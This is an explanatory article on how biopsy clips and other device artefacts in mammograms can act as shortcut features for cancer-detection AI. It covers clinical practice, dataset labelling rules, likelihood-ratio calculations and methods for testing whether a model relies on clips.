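# Biopsy clips and other device artefacts as shortcuts in mammography AI

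## Mammograms, biopsy clips and cancer labels

Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast. Health services use it to look for cancer in women without symptoms and to investigate a lump or other finding. Fat lets most of the radiation through and appears dark, glandular tissue and tumours absorb more and appear paler, and calcium and metal appear white. Neural-network software can now analyse mammograms. It takes the images from an exam and returns a score that should rise with the likelihood of cancer.

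A biopsy clip is a marker, usually a few millimetres long, that a radiologist leaves where a needle has taken a sample of breast tissue. It is visible on a mammogram and means that someone once found that spot suspicious enough to sample. If clips are more common in the cancer images used to train a model than in the other training images, the model can learn to use the clip as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease and may not predict the label elsewhere. Whether this can happen depends on when in a woman's care the clip appears and how her images are labelled.

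### From the screening exam to the clip and after

A screening exam is a routine mammogram for a woman without symptoms. The radiographer takes two views of each breast, one from above (craniocaudal) and one at an angle from the side (mediolateral oblique). If the woman has never had a biopsy, none of the four images contains a clip, even if one shows a cancer.

Most women then receive a normal result. The service recalls the others for assessment, and most of them turn out not to have cancer, according to England's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, updated in January 2026. At assessment, the woman in our example has a diagnostic exam, a mammogram taken to investigate a finding. It may include magnified views, images taken with pressure on one small area, or tomosynthesis, which reconstructs the breast in thin slices. Ultrasound and a clinical examination usually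 follow, and no clip has been placed yet.

Radiologists in many countries summarise their reading on the BI-RADS scale (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), which runs from 0 to 6:

- 0: incomplete, more imaging needed
- 1: negative
- 2: benign finding
- 3: probably benign
- 4: suspicious
- 5: highly suggestive of malignancy
- 6: cancer already proven by biopsy

Categories 4 and 5 normally lead to a biopsy. Category 3 sometimes does, if the woman and her doctor would rather have an answer now than wait a few months for another image.

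*Image-guided breast biopsy and localisation* (Bick, Trimboli and colleagues, 2020) describes the two main biopsy techniques. In a core needle biopsy, generally guided by ultrasound, a spring-loaded needle takes three to five separate cores. In a vacuum-assisted biopsy, generally guided by X-ray or MRI, suction draws tissue into a thicker needle, which stays in place while it cuts multiple samples totalling a gram or more. This can completely remove a lesion smaller than a centimetre. At the end of either procedure, the radiologist may release a clip into the biopsy site.

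The first mammogram that shows the clip is the post-procedure mammogram, taken to document the clip's position. Some clinics take it right after the biopsy, others when the woman returns for her result. Apart from the clip, it differs from a screening exam in its views and may show a fresh haematoma. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Stereotactic/Tomosynthesis Guided Breast Interventional Procedures* calls for a craniocaudal view and, instead of the usual oblique view, a 90° lateral view.

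Clinicians place the clip before the pathologist reports, so it marks a biopsy and not necessarily a cancer. *Hydrogel-Coated Clips Are Associated with a Higher Risk of Dislocation* (Swoboda, Deeg and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of 350 patients with clips in Innsbruck. In that series, 65.7% of the lesions were malignant, so the clips marked both malignant and non-malignant lesions. The percentage does not carry over to other clinics, because the study covered one referral centre and excluded patients who had chemotherapy before surgery.

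The radiologist next checks that the pathology explains what the images showed. If the result is benign and fits the images, the woman goes back to screening with the clip still in her breast. The clip can stay there permanently, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's patient leaflet *X-ray guided Vacuum Assisted Biopsy*. Every later screening exam that covers the site will show the clip.

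If the biopsy finds cancer, the surgeon normally removes the clip with the tumour, and an X-ray of the specimen confirms that the clip is out. Any mammogram taken between biopsy and surgery shows a proven cancer and a clip in the same breast. That interval lasts months when the woman has drug treatment first (neoadjuvant therapy). The tumour may then shrink until no scan can find it, leaving only the clip to mark its location.

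### What clips are made of and how they look

Radiologists use a clip mainly so that the biopsy site can be found again. A vacuum biopsy can remove the whole visible lesion, and a haematoma can hide what is left. A clip also lets radiologists confirm that the lesion seen on ultrasound is the one seen on the mammogram. When several lesions in one breast are biopsied, radiologists use clips of different shapes to tell them apart.

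Portnow, Thornton and colleagues (2019), in *Biopsy Marker Standardization*, reviewed every biopsy clip seen at one New York cancer centre between January 2012 and January 2018 and matched the mammograms to manufacturers' catalogues. They found 38 shapes from six manufacturers, including the ribbon, coil, heart, hourglass, top hat, butterfly, infinity and stoplight, and had mammograms of 37. The smallest with a stated size, the mini cork, measures 1.8 by 0.9 mm, while some nitinol markers reach 12 mm. Different reports also use different names for the same clip; the cork has been called a bar, a cylinder and a rectangle. Some reports from outside the centre omit the shape altogether. These inconsistencies and omissions make it harder to find clips by searching report text. The catalogue covers only one centre up to 2018, so newer products are missing.

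Most of these clips are made of titanium or stainless steel. A few contain no metal and are made of carbon-coated ceramic, carbon-coated zirconium oxide or a heat-resistant polymer. The difference matters little on a mammogram, because all available markers are visible there, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Ultrasound-Guided Percutaneous Breast Interventional Procedures*. A metal clip appears as a small, very white shape with sharp edges. Its outline changes with the angle of the X-ray beam. Portnow and colleagues show a barrel-shaped clip that looks like an open coil and a heart-shaped clip that looks like a buckle.

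Many clips come embedded in a carrier such as collagen, starch pellets, a pad of microfibre or a hydrogel, a gel that takes up water and swells. The carrier is mainly there for ultrasound, on which a bare clip can be hard to find, so how long a clip stays visible depends on the type of imaging. Corsi, Sorrentino and colleagues (2013), in *Preoperative Localization and Surgical Margins in Conservative Breast Surgery*, write that the body absorbs a collagen plug in six to eight weeks. Portnow and colleagues write that one hydrogel product adds 12 to 15 months of ultrasound visibility. The metal core outlasts both and stays visible on mammograms until someone removes it. Since a swollen hydrogel is mostly water, it should add at most a faint, soft-edged density around the metal. Years later, a gel-based clip appears in a model's input as much the same bright object as a plain clip.

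The clip does not always sit where the lesion is. Swoboda and colleagues compared four products and found that the hydrogel clip had moved out of the lesion in 38% of cases, against 9% to 20% for the other three. They suggest that the swelling gel pushes the clip back along the needle track. Across all four products, the average displacement was 4.2 mm and the largest was 20 mm. A troubleshooting guide titled *Tomosynthesis-Guided Biopsy* cites rates of 13.1% and 28% for shifts of more than a centimetre after X-ray-guided biopsy. The clip and the tissue that prompted the biopsy can therefore appear in different parts of the image, which will matter when researchers try to separate a model's response to the clip from its response to the tissue.

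### Objects that resemble clips

A surgeon leaves a surgical clip during an operation, usually to mark the bed of a removed tumour, so it indicates past treatment, whereas a biopsy clip indicates only past sampling. The two can look similar. Portnow and colleagues give the length of the surgical clip as 6 mm and that of the thinnest linear biopsy marker as 5 mm, the same as the radioactive seeds that some surgeons use to find a tumour. The uses of the two clips also overlap. In *Comparative Evaluation of USG-Guided Single Tissue Marker Versus Multiple Tissue Marker Placements*, an Indian study of ten patients, radiologists placed ordinary surgical clips in tumours before chemotherapy. A dataset that records only "clip present" may mix the two kinds.

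Localisation wires are easier to tell apart. A radiologist inserts a long, thin, flexible wire into or alongside the lesion to guide the surgeon, and it stays in place until the operation. It therefore appears only on images taken in the run-up to surgery. The radiologist often aims the wire at the biopsy clip, in which case both appear in the same image.

Calcifications are the hardest case because they are small and white like clips, but they are part of the breast and some are signs of cancer. Portnow and colleagues show an hourglass clip that could be mistaken for a benign coarse calcification, and a buckle clip that looks like a calcified rim in one view and clearly like a buckle in the other. The patient with the buckle clip also had real calcifications next to it, and the biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts). An algorithm that erases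 every small bright object would remove such calcifications along with the clip.

### How common clip placement is

American and Australian bodies now treat the clip as routine. The American College of Radiology recommends one after X-ray-guided biopsy and says placement should be "strongly considered" after ultrasound-guided core biopsy. The review *Core Versus Vacuum-Assisted Postbiopsy Breast Clip Migration Rates* calls placement the standard of care for all needle types. In Australia, the Department of Health's *Guidance for the use of marker clips by BreastScreen Australia* (2018) said that clips "are not required for every biopsy" and listed the circumstances that called for one. BreastScreen Australia's *The use of Mammographically Guided Vacuum Assisted Breast Biopsy (VABB)* (2025) calls them the standard of care for both core and vacuum-assisted biopsy, though it still refers readers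 to the 2018 document for details.

English guidance is more selective and advises a marker when the change is hard to see, when there are several lesions, or when the biopsy might remove the target. The sample referral letter at its end includes a 20 mm invasive cancer with "no marker". A European expert panel took an intermediate position. *European consensus on pre-operative imaging in breast cancer* (Camps-Herrero, Lo Gullo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of the panel voted against a mandatory clip for every BI-RADS 4 or 5 lesion, while 90% wanted a marker placed before surgery in every cancer that cannot be felt. Some hospitals go further, and in Innsbruck a clip is standard after core biopsy.

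American billing data do not show how often radiologists follow these recommendations. The procedure codes listed in Aetna's *Breast Biopsy Procedures* cover a biopsy with placement of a clip "when performed", so a claim looks the same with or without a clip. Radiologists do have more occasions to place one, as image-guided breast biopsies under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, rose from 124,423 in 2004 to 187,914 in 2016.

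When every biopsy ends with a clip, the clip indicates little more than that a biopsy took place. If radiologists instead choose which patients get one, clips are also associated with lesions that are small, hard to see on ultrasound, or due for chemotherapy. The pattern a model learns under one policy therefore differs from the pattern under the other.

### How a classifier learns from labelled images

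To train a classifier, developers collect mammograms and attach a label to each, say 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. The network computes a score p between 0 and 1 from the pixels, and a loss function measures how far the score is from the label y. A common choice is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

With natural logarithms, a cancer image that scores 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, and one that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Training adjusts the network's millions of weights to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The formula does not refer to tumours, so any pattern of pixels that helps to separate the ones from the zeros lowers the loss. A biopsy clip is an easy pattern to learn because it is a crisp white object with one of a few standard shapes. Developers can add outlines of the lesions to guide the learning, but the outlines take radiologists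 time to draw, and many datasets have none.

Pathology is the stronger source of cancer labels. An exam counts as cancer if a tissue sample confirmed the disease within a set period around the exam date, and as cancer-free if the biopsy was benign or later follow-up found no cancer. The period matters because a label that covers every exam on file for a woman with cancer, rather than only those before her biopsy, includes images that show the new clip.

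BI-RADS labels are easier to get, since the category is already in the report. Developers can count categories 1 and 2 as negative and 4 and 5 as positive, but the model then learns to reproduce a radiologist's suspicion, which is often wrong about an individual lesion. Including category 6 adds images that were, by definition, taken after a biopsy.

### Measuring performance

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The counts below are hypothetical and cover 1,000 screening exams, 10 of which contain a cancer.

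| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Score below threshold | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers above the threshold, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free exams below it, 891 of 990, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of cancer-free exams above it, 99 of 990, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of all exams above the threshold that contain cancer, 8 of 107, or about 7.5%. It depends heavily on how common cancer is. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where half the women have cancer, it would be about 89%.

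AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer image scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cancer image, with ties counting half. It ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect model. In the example there are 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one cancer exam and one cancer-free exam, and an AUC of 0.90 means the model puts 8,910 of them in the right order.

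All of these are averages, so they can obscure poor performance on a small group. Suppose that 20 of the 990 cancer-free exams show an old biopsy clip, and that all 20 are among the 99 false positives. The overall false positive rate is still 10%, but it is 100% among the women with clips and about 8% among the rest. Even if those 20 exams outscored every cancer in the set, only 200 of the 9,900 pairs would be misranked as a result, lowering AUC by 0.02.

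## When a clip predicts cancer and when it does not

A biopsy clip on a mammogram can be strong evidence of cancer or no evidence at all, depending on when the radiographer took the image, what the biopsy found, and whether a surgeon has since operated.

### Before the biopsy, after it and years later

A model could learn nothing about clips from a training set containing only images taken before each woman's first biopsy. The dataset behind *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) comes close to this. It contains 229,426 screening exams from 141,473 patients in New York, with cancer labels taken from the pathology reports of biopsies within 120 days of the screening mammogram. The screening exam usually leads to the biopsy, so the new clip is placed after the image is taken. *A Hypersensitive Breast Cancer Detector* (2020) similarly links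 197,587 American screening exams to later biopsies. Women in either dataset may still have clips from earlier biopsies, but those clips are unrelated to the biopsy that determines the label.

After a biopsy finds cancer, every image taken before surgery that shows the new clip has a cancer label. Drug treatment before surgery leaves time for more such images.

A clip left after a benign biopsy looks the same as one left after a malignant biopsy, but the pathology label is 0. If a dataset contained the post-procedure mammogram of every woman who had a biopsy, and every biopsy ended with a clip, the chance of cancer in an image with a clip would equal the share of biopsies that find cancer. The chance may be higher in real datasets, because women with cancer often have more imaging before their operation, while the others return to routine screening.

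Clips still visible on a screening exam years after biopsy belong mainly to women whose biopsy was benign, because surgeons remove most clips placed in cancers along with the tumour. Such a clip is therefore little reason to expect cancer in the current image.

### How many biopsies are benign

The share of biopsies with benign results depends on which women have them. *Reducing false-positive biopsies with deep neural networks* (2020) uses the same New York screening data and reports that 6,788 of 8,842 outlined lesions with a biopsy diagnosis (77%) were benign. *Early detection of breast cancer*, a review of additional ultrasound for women with dense breasts, found that 86.3% to 91.6% of biopsies did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. The share was much lower in *Association of Mammographic Density with Pathologic Findings*, a small series in which 63 of 131 women (48%) had benign results,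 and in the Innsbruck series of patients with clips, where about a third of the lesions were not malignant.

A fresh clip helps predict cancer even where most biopsies are benign. In the New York data, 23% of the lesions were malignant, whereas fewer than 1 in 100 American screening exams contain a cancer. Even at the lowest yield in the ultrasound review, 8.4%, a woman who had just had a biopsy would be about ten times as likely to have cancer as the average woman being screened.

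### What two labelling rules let in

Many training sets mix images from different points in this sequence. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a cancer classifier on American and British exams. They counted an exam as cancer if it had a malignant biopsy within 12 months or a BI-RADS 6 label. They counted an exam as non-cancer if there was no biopsy after the 12 months and two years of follow-up stayed at BI-RADS 3 or below. An exam could still count as non-cancer if a biopsy within the 12 months found benign or high-risk tissue. They excluded all other exams.

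The BI-RADS 6 clause allows images taken after the diagnosis, and many of those should show a clip. In the American training data, 2,617 of the 3,467 cancers (75%) came from diagnostic exams, compared with 20% of the non-cancers. Images taken between biopsy and surgery would normally be in the diagnostic group, but many other diagnostic exams come before the biopsy, so these percentages don't show how many images contain clips. Tsue and colleagues erased view markers and other objects outside the breast, but not clips inside it.

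Their training procedure may strengthen the pattern. They first trained the network on small square patches, centred on the tumour for cancers and placed at random in the breast for non-cancers. A clip in a tumour would nearly always fall inside the patch, while a clip in a cancer-free breast would often fall outside it. Clips would therefore be rarer in non-cancer patches than in non-cancer images, so they would predict cancer better at this stage than in the whole dataset.

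Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, trained on 217,672 mammograms from the public part of EMBED, a collection from Emory University. They based their labels on BI-RADS categories alone, counting 1 and 2 as negative and 4, 5 and 6 as positive. They excluded category 0 images but included the diagnostic images that followed. For a woman recalled from screening, this rule drops the screening image, which cannot show a clip placed after the recall, and keeps the later images, which might.

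The positive class used by Kundu and colleagues contains 6,263 images in BI-RADS category 4, 368 in category 5 and 715 in category 6. Roughly one positive image in ten therefore comes from a woman who already had biopsy-proven cancer. Most of the category 4 and 5 images should be from before the biopsy, and many of them show no cancer. *Deep learning of mammogram images to reduce unnecessary breast biopsies* describes BI-RADS 4 patients whose results ranged from benign tissue, through atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), to invasive cancer. A clip that predicts this label is predicting a radiologist's category, and cancer only indirectly.

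Category 6 can make up a much larger share. *Breast cancer mammographic diagnosis performance in a public health institution* reports 201 category 6 results among 9,668 single-breast examinations at one hospital in 2013, more than category 4 (137) and category 5 (49) combined. Under the same BI-RADS rule, 52% of the positives there would be cancers already proven by biopsy.

Kundu and colleagues do not report the number of clips. Tsue and colleagues break their data down by view marker, source, exam type and scanner, but not by clip. Judging by the labelling rules, clips are probably more common among the positive images in these two training sets, but neither paper measures this.

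### From clip counts to a likelihood ratio

An invented training set shows what such an imbalance would do.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 300 | 450 | 750 |
| No clip | 700 | 8,550 | 9,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The likelihood ratio of a clip is the share of cancer images that show one divided by the share of non-cancer images that show one. Here it is 30% divided by 5%, or 6. Cancer is present in 40% of the images with a clip and 7.6% of those without, so a clip predicts cancer even though most images with clips are cancer-free.

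Consider a model that can detect only whether a clip is present. If a fraction q of the images in some group are cancers and the model gives all of them the score p, the average loss in that group is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q, so the loss is lowest when the score equals the group's cancer rate. Training would push this model towards a score of 0.40 for every image with a clip and 0.076 for every image without one. Its average loss would be 0.298, compared with 0.325 for the best constant score, and its AUC would be 0.625. A full network can also use the tissue, so its gain from the clip depends on how many cancers are hard to recognise from tissue alone.

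Now suppose a developer takes the ratio of 6 to a screening clinic where 8.5 women per 1,000 have cancer. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of cancer by the likelihood ratio:

odds with a clip = 6 × 8.5/991.5 ≈ 0.051,

which is a probability of about 4.9%. The calculation allows for cancer being rarer in the clinic than in the training set, and it still puts a woman with a clip at nearly six times the average risk. That estimate is correct only if the ratio of 6 also holds in the clinic.

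It need not hold, because the ratio depends on how many cancer images come from after the biopsy. Let b be the share of women who carry an old clip, and assume it is the same with and without cancer. Let a be the share of cancer images taken after the biopsy that found the cancer, and assume that all of these show a clip. A fraction a + (1 − a)b of the cancer images then contains a clip, and the likelihood ratio is

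1 + a(1 − b)/b.

If 5% of women carry an old clip (b = 5%), the ratio reaches 6 when only 26% of the cancer images were taken after the biopsy. The ratio is 2.9 when that share is 10%, about the share of category 6 among the positives of Kundu and colleagues, and 10.9 when it is 52%, the share at the hospital with many category 6 exams. When no cancer image was taken after the biopsy, the ratio is 1 and the clip does not predict cancer. The association weakens as more women carry old clips. If b were 10%, the same 26% would give a ratio of 3.3.

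### Clips in real screening exams

Dataset descriptions rarely give the counts of clips among cancers and non-cancers needed to replace these invented numbers with real ones. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) labels EMBED images for circular and triangular skin markers, implants, devices, and compression or magnification structures, but has no separate class for biopsy clips. *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025), which uses Thai data, removes images with "foreign bodies such as pacemakers", which may or may not include clips. Schnitzler, Ruppert and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Detection of Post-Operative Clips in Mammography*, outlined clips in 884 mammograms and 517 tomosynthesis images, but these were surgical clips in women who had had breast-conserving surgery.

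Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, examined part of OPTIMAM, the database that supplied the British exams for Tsue and colleagues. They found bright areas caused by an implant or medical device in 7,134 of 808,585 images, and in 2,605 of 39,996 people. They do not report clips separately or break the figures down by cancer label. They also note that a clip or other device may affect the exposure and the image processing. If so, an image with a clip could differ from other images beyond the few pixels the clip covers.

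Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) report clips by cancer outcome in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of how a commercial tool scored screening exams at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Of 24,427 women, each with one exam, 2,493 (10.2%) had a clip and no recorded breast surgery. The true share with clips is probably higher, because the researchers put all 2,647 women with past surgery in a separate group, whether or not they also had a clip.

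| | Cancer | No cancer | Total | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, no surgery | 20 | 2,473 | 2,493 | 8.0 |
| Neither clip nor surgery | 164 | 19,123 | 19,287 | 8.5 |

Clips appear in 20 of these 184 cancers (10.9%) and in 2,473 of the 21,596 non-cancers (11.5%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.95. With only 20 cancers in the clip group, the 95% confidence interval for its cancer prevalence is wide, from 5.2 to 12.4 per 1,000. A standard approximation puts the likelihood ratio between about 0.6 and 1.4, which rules out a value near 6. If the risk were 4.9%, the clip group would have contained about 122 cancers rather than 20.

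The grouping helps to explain this result, because a woman whose biopsy found cancer would normally have had surgery and been counted in the surgery group. The women with a clip and no surgery were therefore mainly those with benign biopsies. Prevalence in the surgery group was also close to average, at 7.9 per 1,000.

The study's methods and the differences between its groups could shift the ratio a little. Ambinder and colleagues identified clips through an automated keyword search of the findings section of mammogram reports. Women whose clips were not mentioned there were counted in the reference group, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller. Women with clips were also slightly older than the reference group (62 against 60 on average) and more often had dense breasts (64.0% against 55.1%). Older age and dense tissue are both associated with a higher risk of cancer,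 so adjusting for them would probably lower the ratio. The published comparison of prevalence does not adjust for either and comes from a single institution.

### What the shape of a clip could add

A network may be able to detect not only whether a clip is present but also some of the shapes that Portnow and colleagues catalogued. Two different shapes in one breast suggest two biopsies. If a hospital buys most of its clips from one manufacturer, the shape would also be a clue to the hospital. If a manufacturer sells a certain shape with its vacuum needles, the shape would be a clue to the biopsy method, and so to the kind of lesion. Both links are conjecture until someone tabulates clip shapes by hospital and by needle.

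Clip shapes could matter because the share of biopsies that find cancer differs so much between hospitals. If a referral hospital with Innsbruck's malignancy rate used only ribbon clips, and a screening service with the New York rate used only coils, the odds of cancer in images taken just after the biopsy would be 1.9 for a ribbon and 0.3 for a coil. The odds would be about six times as high for the ribbon, though the shape has nothing to do with the disease. At a third hospital with different suppliers, predicting cancer from clip shape would be useless or misleading.

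Researchers could test whether clips are linked to hospitals by training a classifier to identify the hospital from small crops around clips. They would need to compare it with a classifier trained on crops of the same size without clips, since scanners and image processing also differ between hospitals. Shrinking the images limits what either the classifier or a cancer model can learn about clip shape. Tsue and colleagues shrank whole images to roughly half their native resolution, which would blur the smallest clips.

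### A past biopsy as information about risk

Some models estimate a woman's chance of developing cancer over the coming years instead of detecting cancer in the current image. For these models, a past biopsy is ordinary evidence. The Gail model, a widely used risk calculator, uses the number of breast biopsies a woman has had and whether any showed atypical hyperplasia, an overgrowth of abnormal cells. A biopsy that finds no cancer can still find something that matters later. *A Hypersensitive Breast Cancer Detector* has a separate "high risk" label for tissue that is likely to develop into cancer, while Tsue and colleagues can count an exam with such a biopsy as non-cancer. Both labelling choices are reasonable, but they suit different predictions.

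A clip is a poor substitute for the biopsy record because it does not show what the pathologist found. Where clinics place clips selectively, as English guidance advises, many women with a past biopsy have none. Surgeons may also remove an area of atypia to check for cancer, which can mean removing the clip with it. At Johns Hopkins, a woman who had such an excision would be in the surgery group, so the clip group may contain fewer high-risk results than a group of all women with past biopsies. The clip group's cancer rate covers about a year after the exam, so it does not show whether a past biopsy raises the risk over five or ten years.

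Developers of a risk model can enter the number of biopsies and their results from the medical record as separate inputs, and estimate the weight of each using exams from before any cancer diagnosis. If the network instead learns from the clip, and its training set includes images taken between biopsy and surgery, it will treat clips from old benign biopsies partly as signs of cancer, because some clips in the training images mark cancers that had already been found.

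The case for using the clip is weaker in a detection tool, because the radiologist can see the clip and usually has the woman's history. If the clip has already raised the score, she may count the same biopsy twice when deciding whether to recall the woman.

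## From association to reliance: definitions and tests

A likelihood ratio describes a dataset. A developer can calculate it before training any model, and even a ratio of 10 does not show that a model trained on those images responds to clips, or that the response causes errors. The argument that clips are a harmful shortcut has five premises:

1. The clip is visible in the images the model receives.
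2. The clip predicts the cancer label in the training data.
3. The model encodes the clip: its internal features reveal whether an image contains one.
4. The model relies on the clip: changing the clip and nothing else changes the score.
5. The clip predicts cancer much less well, or not at all, in the clinics that use the model.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because it can be false even when the ones above it are true.

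### What evidence each premise needs

Whether a clip is visible depends on how far the developer shrinks the image. On a detector with pixels 0.07 mm wide, the smallest clip that Portnow and colleagues list covers about 26 by 13 pixels. It covers about 13 by 6 pixels in half-size images like those of Tsue and colleagues, and about 4 by 2 if a developer shrinks an image from 3,328 pixels high to 512. A developer can check whether clips are still visible by inspecting a sample of the shrunken images. A visible clip may still be unrelated to the label, for instance if all the images were taken before the biopsy that determines the label.

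Counting clips among the cancers and non-cancers in the training set shows whether the clip predicts the label. Tsue and colleagues use "dataset bias" to mean a difference in cancer prevalence between the values of an attribute, here "clip" and "no clip". The network can learn from such a difference, but this may improve its predictions only slightly if the tissue already separates most cancers from non-cancers, or if few images contain a clip.

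Testing for encoding requires access to the model's internals. The network of Tsue and colleagues turns each image into 1,280 numbers, called features, and a final layer combines them into one score. The features can encode the presence of a clip even if the final layer gives that information no weight.

The claim that a model relies on clips is causal, so the direct test is to edit the clip in an image and see whether the model's score changes. A model that relies on clips does not necessarily make more mistakes, because in a clinic that mostly sees women between biopsy and surgery, a clip may predict cancer as well as it did in training.

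To show that the association between clips and cancer does not hold where a model is used, researchers need cancer rates with and without clips among the women the model will score. The Johns Hopkins study by Ambinder and colleagues reports these rates for one institution, where cancer was about equally common in both groups. This finding describes the women and their images, and would hold even if no model used clips.

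If all five premises are true, some women receive scores that are too high. These scores cause harm only if they change what someone does, for example by crossing the threshold at which a radiologist looks again and recalls the woman.

### Confounders, unfamiliar objects and clinical information

A feature counts as a shortcut only if the model uses it because it predicted the label in training, so a change in the score after editing the image does not by itself prove that the edited feature is a shortcut.

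A confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together, whether or not anyone trains a model. In a training set with BI-RADS 6 exams, the timing of the exam is a confounder, because an exam after a positive biopsy tends to have both a clip and a cancer label. Confounders can also distort an evaluation. At Johns Hopkins, age or breast density could explain some of the difference in scores between women with and without clips.

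A model can also make errors because an object is unfamiliar. If developers exclude every image with a clip from the training set, training never adjusts the network's response to clips, and a clip in a later image could push the score up or down. Such errors don't require an association between clips and cancer. Adding images with clips to the training set, in equal proportions among cancers and non-cancers, should reduce them.

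Some features other than the disease itself are legitimate clinical information. Tsue and colleagues note that diagnostic exams contain more cancers and that dense breasts carry a higher risk, so a model that learns either correlation has arguably learned a valid signal. In such cases, it helps to ask whether the association holds among the women the model will score and whether the user expects the score to include it. Both can be true of a past biopsy in a risk model, but the Johns Hopkins figures suggest that the association does not hold among women scored by a tool that detects cancer at screening.

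### A clip that looks like a calcification

A model that marks a biopsy clip as suspicious, as the commercial tool did in two of Ambinder and colleagues' examples, may have learned to link clips with cancer. It may also have learned, correctly, that some small bright specks are malignant calcifications, which a clip can resemble.

Schnitzler and colleagues found that both software and radiologists confuse surgical clips with calcifications. They trained a network to outline the two and compared it with two radiologists on test images from several institutions. The network labelled 12% of calcifications as clips when judged against one radiologist and 10.2% against the other, and it labelled 5% and 2.6% of clips as calcifications. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about 5% of each. A clip pointing along the X-ray beam can appear as a single bright dot, and the test set had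 no second view to help tell it from a calcification.

Cancer-detection software also marks benign calcifications, which made up 40% of the findings that AI flagged in a set of false-positive tomosynthesis exams, according to AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*. A mark on a clip could be the same kind of error.

If a clip raises the score only because it looks like calcification, the model relies on the clip but is not taking a shortcut. Erasing the clip would lower the score, but what the model learned in training was to detect calcification, a real sign of disease. The training set may have contained no clips. A false alarm is just as unwelcome to the woman in either case, but the remedy differs. Removing all images with clips from the training set would eliminate a learned link between clips and cancer. It would not stop the model from confusing clips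 with calcification, and it would remove the examples that could teach the model that clips are harmless.

To distinguish these causes, a developer could train the model twice, with and without the images that contain clips, and then insert clips into the same test images. If the response to the clips disappears in the model trained without them, it came from a learned link, whereas a response that remains suggests resemblance or unfamiliarity. If a learned link and either of the other causes both contribute, the response would shrink without disappearing.

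Researchers outside the company usually cannot retrain a commercial tool, but the marks made by the tool at Johns Hopkins offer them one clue. It marks suspected calcifications with a diamond and soft-tissue findings with a circle. A diamond over a metal clip would fit the explanation that the tool mistakes the clip for a calcification, though a tool that had learned to associate clips with cancer might also mark it with a diamond.

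### Comparing groups of images

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers published since 2010 and analysed 37 in detail. They concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people questioning him.

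The simplest check is to report a model's results separately for women with and without clips. It matters which results, as an example with normally distributed scores shows. Let the scores in every group have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for non-cancers without a clip and a mean of a for cancers without a clip. The difference between one score from each group then has mean a and variance 2, so

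AUC = Φ(a/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an AUC of 0.80, a = √2 Φ⁻¹(0.80) ≈ 1.19. Now suppose a clip adds m = 0.5 to every score, and set the threshold at 1.28, which 10% of the non-cancers without a clip exceed.

| | No clip | Clip |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, no cancer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean score, cancer | 1.19 | 1.69 |
| AUC within the group | 0.80 | 0.80 |
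| False positive rate | 10% | 22% |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 66% |

The clip raises cancer and non-cancer scores equally, so AUC is the same with and without a clip, but the false positive rate more than doubles with one. A developer who reported only AUC by clip status would miss this increase.

Tsue and colleagues use the term model bias for a model's learned tendency to give higher scores to images with the attribute value that has the higher cancer prevalence. They check for it by comparing average scores and by computing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. In the example, m measures the size of the bias, and the gap between clip and no-clip scores within the same class is about 0.20. Cancers and non-cancers need separate comparisons because a group with more cancers should have a higher average score even if the model has no bias.

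A difference in scores between women with and without clips does not establish reliance, because the images come from different women. A biopsy scar could also raise the scores. Researchers could match the women for age and breast density and add a third group who had a benign biopsy but received no clip. The match would still be imperfect, because radiologists have reasons for leaving a clip in one woman and not in another.

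### Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting subsets

Tsue and colleagues also divide the test set so that a shortcut helps in one part and hurts in the other. Applied to clips, the bias-aligned subset contains cancers with a clip and non-cancers without one. The bias-conflicting subset contains cancers without a clip and non-cancers with one. With the scores from the example, the two AUCs are

aligned: Φ((a + m)/√2) = Φ(1.195) ≈ 0.88

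conflicting: Φ((a − m)/√2) = Φ(0.488) ≈ 0.69.

A gap of almost 0.20 appears although AUC is 0.80 among women with clips and 0.80 among women without. Under the same assumptions, a researcher can work backwards from the two AUCs to the size of the shift:

m = [Φ⁻¹(aligned AUC) − Φ⁻¹(conflicting AUC)]/√2.

The overall AUC conceals most of this. Let p₁ be the share of cancers with a clip and p₀ the share of non-cancers with one. A formula in the supplement of Tsue and colleagues then gives

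overall AUC ≈ 0.80 + 0.084 p₁(1 − p₀) − 0.113 p₀(1 − p₁).

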